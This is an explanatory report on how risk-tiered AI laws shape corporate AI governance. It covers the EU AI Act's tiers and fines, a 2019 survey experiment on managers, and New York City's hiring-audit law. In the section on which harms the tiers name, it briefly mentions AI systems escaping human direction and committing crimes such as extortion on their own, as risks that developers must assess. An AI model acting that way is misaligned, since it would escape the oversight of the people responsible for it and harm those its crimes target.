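# How risk-tiered AI regulation affects corporate governance of AI risk

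## How tiered AI laws work and how they can reach inside a company

Risk-tiered AI regulation sorts AI systems or models into classes by the harm they could do and attaches heavier duties to the higher classes. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since August 2024 and applied in stages up to August 2028. The Act bans some uses of AI, permits others under strict duties and leaves most alone. A second set of rules covers the large models that many AI products run on. The duties fall largely on companies, so the law's effect depends on who within each company is responsible for an AI system, who tests it, and whether anyone can stop its release.

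### Four classes of use

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the legal definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Legislators have already sorted AI uses into classes, so a company finds its class by looking up its use in their lists rather than by calculating the risk itself.

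The top class consists of prohibited practices. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring and software that infers employees' emotions at work.

High-risk systems are the tier below the bans, and companies may sell and use them only under strict duties. A system is high-risk if it serves a use named in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is one example. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, as in robot-assisted surgery. According to the European Commission's answers to companies' questions, the provider must run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, make the system keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must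 then also carry out a conformity assessment, which is a documented check against the Act's requirements, and register the system in an EU database.

The third class carries only transparency duties. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. Everything else, such as a spam filter, falls into the minimal-risk class and carries no duties. The Commission puts that class at 85% of AI systems, but the estimate dates from the drafting of the 2021 proposal, before chatbots were widely used.

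### A separate scheme for models

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. It becomes part of an AI system only when somebody adds other components, such as a chat window. A single product can therefore fall under both schemes. For example, a CV-sorting tool built on a language model is a high-risk system, and the underlying model has its own classification.

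The scheme for AI models has two levels, based on how much computing went into training, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much computing. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

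The upper level is for models with systemic risk. *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, a hundred times the lower figure. The most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

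The European Commission can place a model in this tier even if its compute is below the threshold. A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but generally not by pointing to good safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model whose safeguards make a systemic risk acceptable still presents that risk, so it stays in the tier. Developers in the tier therefore start with the same duties, however careful they are.

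### Who carries the duties, and from when

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a retailer, the software firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The provider has most of the duties, but the retailer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that a firm that modifies or rebrands a system can become its provider, so a retailer that resells the tool under its own brand may take over the software firm's duties.

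Under the EU AI Act, only the provider of a general-purpose model has duties for that model, and an employer that buys licences for its staff is not a provider. The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU or whose systems produce output for use there. It exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research, and most testing before a product reaches the market.

Article 99, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, caps the fines that national authorities can impose at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for a breach of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities wrong or misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models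 up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When a national authority sets a fine under Article 99, it must consider the company's technical and organisational measures, its cooperation, and whether the company reported the breach itself. Good internal governance can therefore reduce the fine, though it does not move a system or model to a lower tier.

The table shows when the main duties begin. The dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with additions from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They reflect the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties and added the ninth ban.

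| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI content by generators already on sale before August 2026 |
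| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems, which place the most duties on ordinary companies, are still a year away.

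### Which harms the tiers name

The bans and the high-risk class deal mainly with near-term risks, or harms that already occur, such as a hiring tool that screens out women, a credit score that wrongly denies a loan, or a faulty component in a medical device. EU law places long-term risks, meaning possible catastrophes from more capable AI, in the systemic-risk tier.

The Act describes systemic risk broadly, as large effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, lists the four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which an AI system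 escapes human direction. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, has a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOPs and a similar list, which leaves out manipulation and adds crimes such as extortion or theft that an AI system commits on its own.

The two kinds of risk overlap somewhat. Manipulation appears in both the EU's bans and the Code, and the high-risk class includes safety components in critical infrastructure, where a failure could kill many people. Still, the duties for each kind fall on different companies. For a bank or a hospital, the AI Act is a law about unfair decisions and unsafe products. Only a few developers have a legal duty to consider loss of control. A company that uses an AI agent for its own bookkeeping has no such duty, because the Act has no separate class for agents and does not list bookkeeping as high-risk.

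### The objection that the tiers never measure risk

Critics object that legislators fix risk tiers in advance and never say in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compare AI law with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion (10^-9) per hour of operation. Engineers can test a design against that number. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but sets no number. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no method for calculating risk anywhere from the Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. Two providers of CV-sorting tools could therefore both honestly report an acceptable risk while their tools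 wrongly reject applicants at quite different rates.

In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) criticizes the tiers as largely static, because a system's class depends mostly on whether its intended purpose is on a list and much less on the harm it does where people use it.

Levy and Perl want an authority to set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions of use. A statistical test would then put an upper limit on the system's true failure rate without access to its inner workings. Their example is an automatic braking system, where everyone can agree on what a failure is. The method does not cover deliberate attacks, and it would be harder to apply to a hiring tool, because somebody would first have to decide how many wrongful rejections equal one serious breach of the right to equal treatment. Some legal scholars cited by Gasiola and colleagues think that measuring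 a fundamental right is a contradiction. Gasiola and colleagues disagree, and they see the tiers as a defensible balance between the possible harm, the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. Their example is emotion recognition, which the Act bans at work except for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion is just as great in those cases.

Another argument for fixed classes is that they give companies certainty. This argument is strongest for the compute threshold, because a developer can estimate the FLOPs of a large training run before it begins and so know its tier before it has a model to test. The European Commission also counts all versions that a provider derives from one large training run as a single model, and its officials give legal certainty as the reason.

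Whether a use counts as high-risk depends partly on the provider's judgement, because Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council conceded that their definition of a safety component had been too unclear for providers to apply, and they rewrote it around the purpose the provider intends. The lists can also change, because the Commission has to review them every year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission left the high-risk list alone in its first review, in May 2026, but identified a gap for AI-generated sexual images, which the ninth ban then filled.

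### The elements of AI governance in a company

Corporate governance of AI risk is the set of arrangements by which a company decides which AI risks to take and checks that its staff keep to the decision. Dhiman describes the core of it as listing AI systems, classifying their risk, applying controls in proportion and monitoring the results. For the retailer with the CV-sorting tool, a full set of arrangements would look like this:

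- Board oversight: the directors receive reports on AI risk and question management about them.
- A named owner: one person, perhaps the head of recruitment, answers for the tool.
- An inventory: the company keeps a list of every AI system it uses, including those that individual departments bought for themselves.
- Risk assessment: before use, somebody examines whom the tool could harm and how.
- Approval before release: the tool goes live only after a person with the power to refuse has agreed.
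- Internal audit: staff who do not run the tool check later that the other steps took place.
- Incident reporting: when the tool goes wrong, the news reaches management and, where the law demands it, a regulator.

The AI Act prescribes little of this directly. The European Commission states that the Act requires no particular internal governance and no AI officer. However, providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system with an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff, which comes close to requiring a named owner. The Act also imposes duties that correspond to risk assessment and incident reporting, and its conformity assessment can act as a gate before release. It implies the need for an inventory, since a company cannot classify a system it does not know it has. Board oversight and internal audit remain largely the company's choice.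 The duty to promote AI literacy applies to providers and deployers in every class, but the Digital Omnibus weakened it. Companies must now support the development of AI knowledge among their staff but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

Many companies base their governance on voluntary frameworks. The best known are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that outside bodies can certify a company against, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Dhiman points out that the ISO standard covers an organisation's processes, whereas the AI Act covers particular systems and their sale or use. A company can hold the certificate and still sell a system that breaks the law. It can also have all seven elements in place for reasons unrelated to the Act.

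### Routes from a tier to a company's conduct

The simplest way a tiered law changes a company is by imposing legal duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, for example, the provider of a CV-sorting tool must have a risk management system or face a fine. Changes made to meet these duties should appear mainly in companies the tier covers, and close to the date the rules take effect.

Companies can also prepare early. In August 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's client note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* advised businesses to keep preparing for the high-risk duties despite their postponement. Changes that companies make in preparation would appear before the duties take effect, and some may stall when legislators postpone the date.

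The EU can influence companies based anywhere by controlling access to its market. A provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk system in the EU without a conformity assessment. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU, wherever its maker is headquartered. A company that finds one product cheaper to maintain than two may follow the EU rules everywhere. This is one form of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU.

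Customers can also put pressure on firms that no tier covers. The retailer needs documentation from the maker of its hiring tool and can require it in the contract. In the United States, according to Dhiman, buyers increasingly expect the voluntary NIST framework as a baseline. Investors have reason to make similar demands when a fine can reach 7% of turnover.

Tiers may also affect which systems and risks a company examines. A compliance team with a limited budget will look first at whatever the law names. The company could end up testing its hiring software better while nobody examines the software that sets shop prices. Similarly, a developer could study the four risks in the Code of Practice more closely than one its drafters did not foresee.

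Tiered rules can also lead companies away from better governance. Because higher tiers carry more duties, companies benefit from being in a lower one, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies adjust the measurable features of a system to lower its tier. A provider might describe its product's purpose more narrowly, invoke Article 6(3), or stop a training run just short of 10^25 FLOPs. Some of these choices will be sound. If a recruitment program only removes duplicate applications, its maker is probably right that it poses no significant risk. But the company makes this judgement itself, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is sound.

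Companies can also produce more paperwork without changing their conduct. Dhiman describes organisations in which the legal, security and engineering teams each follow a different framework and keep separate inventories and risk registers for the same systems. These organisations have more documents, but it is harder to tell who is responsible.

Finally, a company may decide not to adopt AI, or may withdraw a tool it already uses. Withdrawing the tool ends its harm along with any benefit. Whether applicants are better off depends on what replaces it, since a recruiter who goes back to reading CVs by hand may be as biased as the software was.

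### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a tier has changed a company comes in four grades. The weakest is stated intention, such as a manager saying in a survey that she would order a bias test if the law required one. A published document is somewhat stronger, such as an AI policy or a safety framework (a developer's written policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks). It shows that the company made a written commitment, though staff may ignore it. The third grade is observed practice, where an auditor, regulator or researcher has seen the company run the test or delay a release because of the result. The strongest is reduced harm, such as fewer qualified people losing a job because of a faulty tool. Evidence of one grade doesn't establish the next, since a company can, for example, faithfully run a bias test that misses the bias.

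At every grade, researchers still have to show that the law caused the change. The retailer may have tested its hiring tool because of the AI Act, because EU data protection law already applied to it, or because a large customer insisted. Attributing the testing to the tier requires comparing companies inside and outside it, or the same companies before and after a date when nothing else explains the change. The top grade is largely out of reach for catastrophic risks, because a disaster that has never happened has no rate that could fall. The best evidence on the systemic-risk tier will therefore usually be observed practice.

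## What managers say they would do when told about AI rules

Stated intentions are the weakest grade of evidence, but researchers can test them rigorously by randomly choosing which managers hear about a law. In August 2019, four researchers did this with 1,245 managers in the United States. Managers who read about AI rules attached more importance to safety and planned to use AI in fewer parts of the business. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) reported the first results in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, and Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) published the final version in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*.

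### What the managers read

The researchers recruited managers through SurveyMonkey, an online survey company, and kept only those at businesses with at least 50 employees. About 43% worked in healthcare, 39% in retail and wholesale, and 19% in transport.

Every manager first read that early adopters of AI were profiting from it. The next paragraph depended on the group. The control group read that companies would need to think about AI strategy, opaque algorithms, biased data, safety and privacy. Because this text already raised the main dangers, a difference between the groups should reflect the mention of law more than the mention of risk. The other four groups read about rules:

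- General AI law: the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress, would make firms that use or sell AI report its effects on safety, bias and privacy to a government agency. The text gave 2020 as the expected start, but the bill stalled, as Larsen and Lee (2022), in *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*, note.
- Sector agency: healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to approve AI products before sale. Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission would probably require retailers to assess and disclose the effects of their AI. Transport managers read that the highway safety agency wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles.
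- Existing law: negligence, employment and civil rights law already applied to AI, so a company that used it to hire or dismiss people could face liability.
- Data privacy law: under a California law about to take effect, firms would have to disclose how they used and stored personal data.

The managers then answered questions about the year ahead. They said how many business processes they would adopt AI in (from zero to ten or more), divided an AI budget among six purposes, and rated the importance of five ethical issues.

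### More concern and fewer uses

On average, managers said they would adopt AI in 3.4 processes. The table shows how each text changed the answers relative to the control group, based on figures from the September 2019 draft.

| Text | Processes with AI | Share of AI budget for strategy | Concerns that clearly rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −0.55 (16%) | +3.0 points | Safety |
| Sector agency | −0.39 (11%) | +2.2 points | Safety, transparency |
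| Existing law | −0.62 (18%) | +2.7 points | Safety, privacy |
| Data privacy law | −0.44 (13%) | +0.4 points | Safety, privacy |

Some of these effects could be due to chance, notably the agency text's effect on adoption and the privacy text's effect on strategy spending. Even the 16% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 31%. The published version has the same pattern. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, a summary by the researchers, reports that all four texts lowered the intention to adopt AI and that three of them raised the strategy share by two to three points.

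Every text raised managers' concern about safety, but none raised their concern about job losses. The researchers suggest that managers find safety easier to act on because accidents can be counted, whereas bias and opacity have no obvious fix. The general-law text named bias and discrimination, yet managers who read it rated bias barely higher than the control group did. A law's stated subject may therefore be a poor predictor of which risks managers become concerned about after reading it.

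The texts had no clear effect on the total AI budget. Under the general-law text, managers took the extra money for strategy mostly from training existing staff (down 2.3 points) and buying AI from vendors (down 1.7 points, which could be chance). Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation makes firms "think". But the questionnaire described this spending as developing an AI strategy that fits the company's overall business strategy, which could mean a sales plan as easily as a risk assessment. The cut in training also conflicts with the aim of the AI Act's literacy duty.

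Among the managers, 39% said managers were mainly responsible for ethical problems with AI in their business, 21% said the vendors, 17% engineers and 17% the government. Reading about regulation did little to change these answers.

Cuéllar and colleagues describe the overall result as a trade-off between attention to ethical issues and adoption of AI. Both changed on average, but the experiment doesn't show that a manager has to give up one to get the other. Transport managers who read about their agency became more concerned about safety without planning fewer uses of AI, although each group had only about 46 transport managers.

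Less adoption is also not necessarily a loss. The survey counted processes but did not record which ones managers would drop, so a retailer giving up a tool that rejects job applicants would count the same as one giving up its spam filter. If the retailer drops the applicant tool and keeps the spam filter, the prospect of regulation has had roughly the effect a tiered law is meant to have. Dropping the spam filter does not benefit the public.

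### Sector rules and the case for tiers

The 2019 draft emphasises that sector-specific rules put managers off less than a general law did. This matters for tiered regulation because a law like the AI Act is general but attaches its heavier duties to named uses. Such a law could discourage harmless uses too if managers react to the fact that AI is now regulated, but it should mostly discourage high-risk uses if they react to the rules for their own use.

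The evidence for the difference is weak. The two effects on adoption differ by only 0.17 of a process, well within the margin of error, and the published article's abstract omits the comparison. The gap also comes almost entirely from healthcare, where the general-law text cut planned adoption by about 18% and the FDA text cut it by about 3%. In retail the two cuts were nearly the same, at 23% and 24%, and in transport neither text had a clear effect.

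If the healthcare result is real, strictness cannot explain it, because approval before sale is a heavier burden than a report to an agency. Healthcare companies already know the FDA, so its rules may have seemed more predictable. The difference in scope could also explain the result. The FDA text dealt with medical software, so a hospital manager who read it had little reason to drop AI from payroll, whereas the general-law text covered any firm that used AI. If scope is the reason, clear boundaries between tiers would limit how much a law discourages low-risk uses.

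European companies have made a related request. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, recommends a more sectoral approach to the AI Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems. It draws on interviews with 15 people from companies and civil society groups and a workshop with 15 stakeholders. The participants had practical experience of the Act, but the group is too small to show how companies in general would respond.

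### Why small firms reacted more

Planned adoption fell mainly in firms with annual revenue below $10 million. Their managers planned to use AI in 21% fewer processes after reading about the general law and 24% fewer after reading about privacy law. In larger firms the reductions were 12% and 2%, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

Lee and colleagues argue that large firms can absorb the cost of regulation more easily. Much of that cost is fixed. For example, a legal opinion on a hiring tool costs about the same whether the tool screens fifty applicants or fifty thousand. The budget answers fit this explanation. After reading about the general law, managers of small firms said they would put 5.8 percentage points more of their AI budget into strategy and 4.6 points less into training. Managers of large firms did not change the strategy share and put 5.4 points more into hiring people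 to run their AI systems.

The researchers also left the actual bill's limits out of the text the managers read. The bill covered only firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal data on more than a million consumers, so many managers of small firms were reacting to a law that would not have applied to them. Managers outside the study can make the same mistake if they hear that a law is coming but not whom it covers. A tiered law therefore protects small firms from unnecessary caution only if they know which tier they are in.

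### How far the result carries

The experiment measured managers' intentions a few minutes after they read a paragraph. Nobody checked what their companies later did, or compared their answers with what the companies disclosed. Lee and colleagues became more careful about this. By November 2019 they had changed their abstract to describe the effects of "information about AI regulation" rather than of regulation itself, and the published title refers to intent, where the draft's title referred to firms' behaviour.

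The respondents were also an unusual group. Two-thirds were women, and about three-quarters reported that their business already used machine learning, although the survey's introduction put the share of companies with any AI in their processes at 47%. Some respondents may have defined AI loosely. Around 70% were managers below executive level, who may have had little say over company-wide AI adoption.

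The survey took place in the United States in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It defined AI as machine learning, computer vision and language processing, which companies then generally had to build or buy. Today an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone, so a manager's plan to adopt less AI may have less effect on how much AI staff use.

Most importantly, none of the four texts described a tiered law. The general-law text implied that every firm using AI would have to report to the government, whereas the AI Act requires nothing for most systems beyond AI literacy among staff. The 16% is therefore not an estimate of the AI Act's effect, and may well overstate it for companies outside the high-risk class. The five ethical issues were all near-term, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether rules make managers think about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

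### Later experiments

The closest later experiment supports the finding on concern. Weisstanner and van Kersbergen (2025), in *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, gave managers of Danish firms information about AI's economic consequences and its regulation. Some of the information made them more concerned about AI, but it did not significantly change which policies they wanted. Firms with extensive experience of AI were more likely both to express concern and to oppose regulation.

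Other unwelcome news can also reduce planned adoption. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports an experiment on 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, in which a video about AI displacing workers reduced intended adoption and advocacy of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The general-law text in the 2019 experiment reduced planned adoption by about 0.2. The comparison is rough because the two surveys measured adoption differently, but it suggests that the prospect of regulation is one deterrent among several and perhaps not the largest.

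Competition has the opposite effect. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a December 2025 European Central Bank survey. About 80% of firms underestimated how widely their competitors used AI, and firms that learned of competitors' past AI investments raised their own planned investment. Managers who hear about a new law will usually hear about their rivals' plans too, and the 2019 experiment cannot show which would influence them more.

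Two German experiments provide partial evidence on whether intentions become actions. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation raised tax advisers' plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, but it changed neither their hiring plans nor the jobs their firms advertised. The study did not track whether the firms later adopted AI. Menkhoff measured adoption in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*. A year after he gave firms information about AI's productivity gains and its use in their industry, adoption was more likely in firms where the respondent had high decision-making authority. A short text can therefore change what a company does if it reaches someone with enough authority. Both experiments used information about the technology, so it is unknown whether a text about legal duties would have a similarly lasting effect.

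There appears to be no randomised experiment on how managers respond to the AI Act itself. In *Risk, Regulation, and Readiness*, a study of German firms, Meyer observes that researchers have paid more attention to the Act's legal provisions than to how businesses interpret it. Opinion surveys fill some of the gap, but their results conflict. Tech Monitor reports that 39% of German companies in one survey expected the Act to bring more legal clarity, while 35% did not. It also cites a global Deloitte survey in which regulatory compliance was among the biggest barriers to adopting AI. In a US survey by Maryland Smith (2024), the University of Maryland's business school, however, companies without AI most often said they saw no clear need for it or lacked the expertise. The 885 executives and middle managers in that survey strongly supported regulation, including outside audits for bias, according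 to Architecture & Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey*. Managers may favour a rule in general and still plan to use less AI once they think it applies to them.

Research inside companies gives more support to the idea that rules attract attention and money. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of such studies, finds that staff who work on AI ethics often cite legal risk to win funding from management. They cite both laws already in force and laws that have yet to take effect, including the AI Act. The argument works best in organisations with an established legal and compliance department, where managers are used to spending on regulatory risk.

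## New York City's hiring law, where employers judge whether they are covered

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial products. The law regulates a single class of tools rather than several tiers, and employers have no duties under it for tools outside that class. It is a test of what happens when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, as the AI Act partly allows for high-risk systems.

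### What the law requires

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend job applicants or employees seeking promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A spreadsheet or a junk mail filter does not count. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the agency that enforces the law, limits the phrase to three situations. The employer must:

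- rely on the tool's output alone,
- give the output more weight than any other criterion, or
- use the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter.

The agency's first draft also covered employers that used the output to "modify" such a conclusion, but the final rule dropped the word.

An employer with a covered tool must have it audited every year. The auditor cannot have helped build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the figures for each group of applicants. At least ten business days beforehand, it must also notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer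 does not have to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

All of these duties fall on the employer, even though most employers lease their tools from a vendor. The AI Act would put most of them on the vendor, but a city has little power over software firms based elsewhere. Employers that use the same tool can share an audit if each one gives the auditor its own data.

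### A bias audit in numbers

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a retailer uses a CV-sorting tool to decide whom to interview, with these invented results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected for interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 108 | 36% | 0.72 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 36% ÷ 50% = 0.72. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

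Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that the tool may be putting a group at an unlawful disadvantage and should be investigated. The ratio alone cannot prove discrimination or rule it out. The retailer would have had to select 12 more women to reach 0.8. However, Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the retailer can publish its ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool.

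The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In a sample audit in the city's rule, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the published reports that Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

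The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, although the first algorithmic hiring case that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled, in 2023, concerned software that rejected older applicants. Tools can also pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, according to a Stanford study reported in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. This could happen if an audit combines different jobs in one calculation. For example, if a tool favoured men for warehouse jobs and women for cashier jobs, the two biases could cancel out and leave a ratio near 1.

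### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report. Only 11 of the 391 employers had posted both documents.

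These rates do not represent employers in general. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top internship providers. The researchers also included employers they already knew had posted reports, which probably raised the rate. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers emailed to applicants.

The students may also have missed documents that were on the websites. Employers put them in page footers, lists of frequently asked questions or privacy notices, and students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Fewer than a third of the documents that students thought might be audit reports were. Ordinary applicants would probably do no better, though the law is meant to help them choose where to apply.

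The 18 reports do not show that hiring changed, but the law almost certainly led employers to publish them. No earlier law required such reports, and most of them contain the ratios that the city's rule prescribes.

### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

An employer with no audit report on its website may or may not be breaking the law. It may not use hiring software, or it may have decided that its software does not substantially assist or replace human judgement. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance because nobody outside the companies knows how many use a covered tool.

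The researchers asked employers to correct any mistakes, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. They may well have been right, but an outsider cannot check, because coverage depends on how much weight each employer gives the software's output.

Suppose two retailers use the same CV-sorting tool. One gives the tool's score more weight than anything else, so it must commission an audit. The other weighs the score and the recruiter's opinion equally, so it has no duties under the law. An applicant rejected by both could look up an audit only for the first, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the second retailer's decision that it is not covered.

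Some employers seem to have misunderstood what the law covers. Several posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover the tool.

### How discretion weakens the law

An employer whose tool produces a low impact ratio has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply. Publishing the ratio could give evidence to the EEOC or to a rejected applicant's lawyer, and a federal discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. An employer with good ratios risks less by publishing, so letting employers judge whether they are covered weakens the law most for the tools that most need scrutiny.

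The published results fit this account. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues say their data cannot prove selective publication. If employers are withholding poor results, the public reports make hiring software look fairer than it is.

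The legal threat behind this incentive may now be weaker. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against "disparate impact", meaning practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. Employers that fear federal enforcement less have less reason to hide a low ratio, but also less reason to fix the tool.

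There is also a case for leaving employers some discretion, since regulators in many fields let companies judge whether a rule covers them, and the exemption rewards employers that rely less on software. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply, though it used them elsewhere. This change is self-reported. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. However, an employer can avoid coverage just as easily by changing how it describes its hiring process.

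They mainly propose defining the class by the software's purpose. Any system that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer gives the result. Both retailers in the example would then have the same duties. But employers would also have to pay for audits of tools whose scores their recruiters largely ignore. The researchers also suggest a central public collection of audit reports and a minimum impact ratio, though any minimum would be somewhat arbitrary.

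### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

New York City's agency can demand information that researchers cannot, but it rarely did. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

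The agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The agency had mostly not used its own formal investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

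All 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits. These companies had accepted that the law applied to them and made some effort to comply. The figures therefore don't measure how many other employers had wrongly decided that the law didn't cover them.

The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This works poorly for this law because applicants often cannot tell whether software assessed them, let alone how much weight it had. Those who tried to complain also had trouble reaching the agency. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

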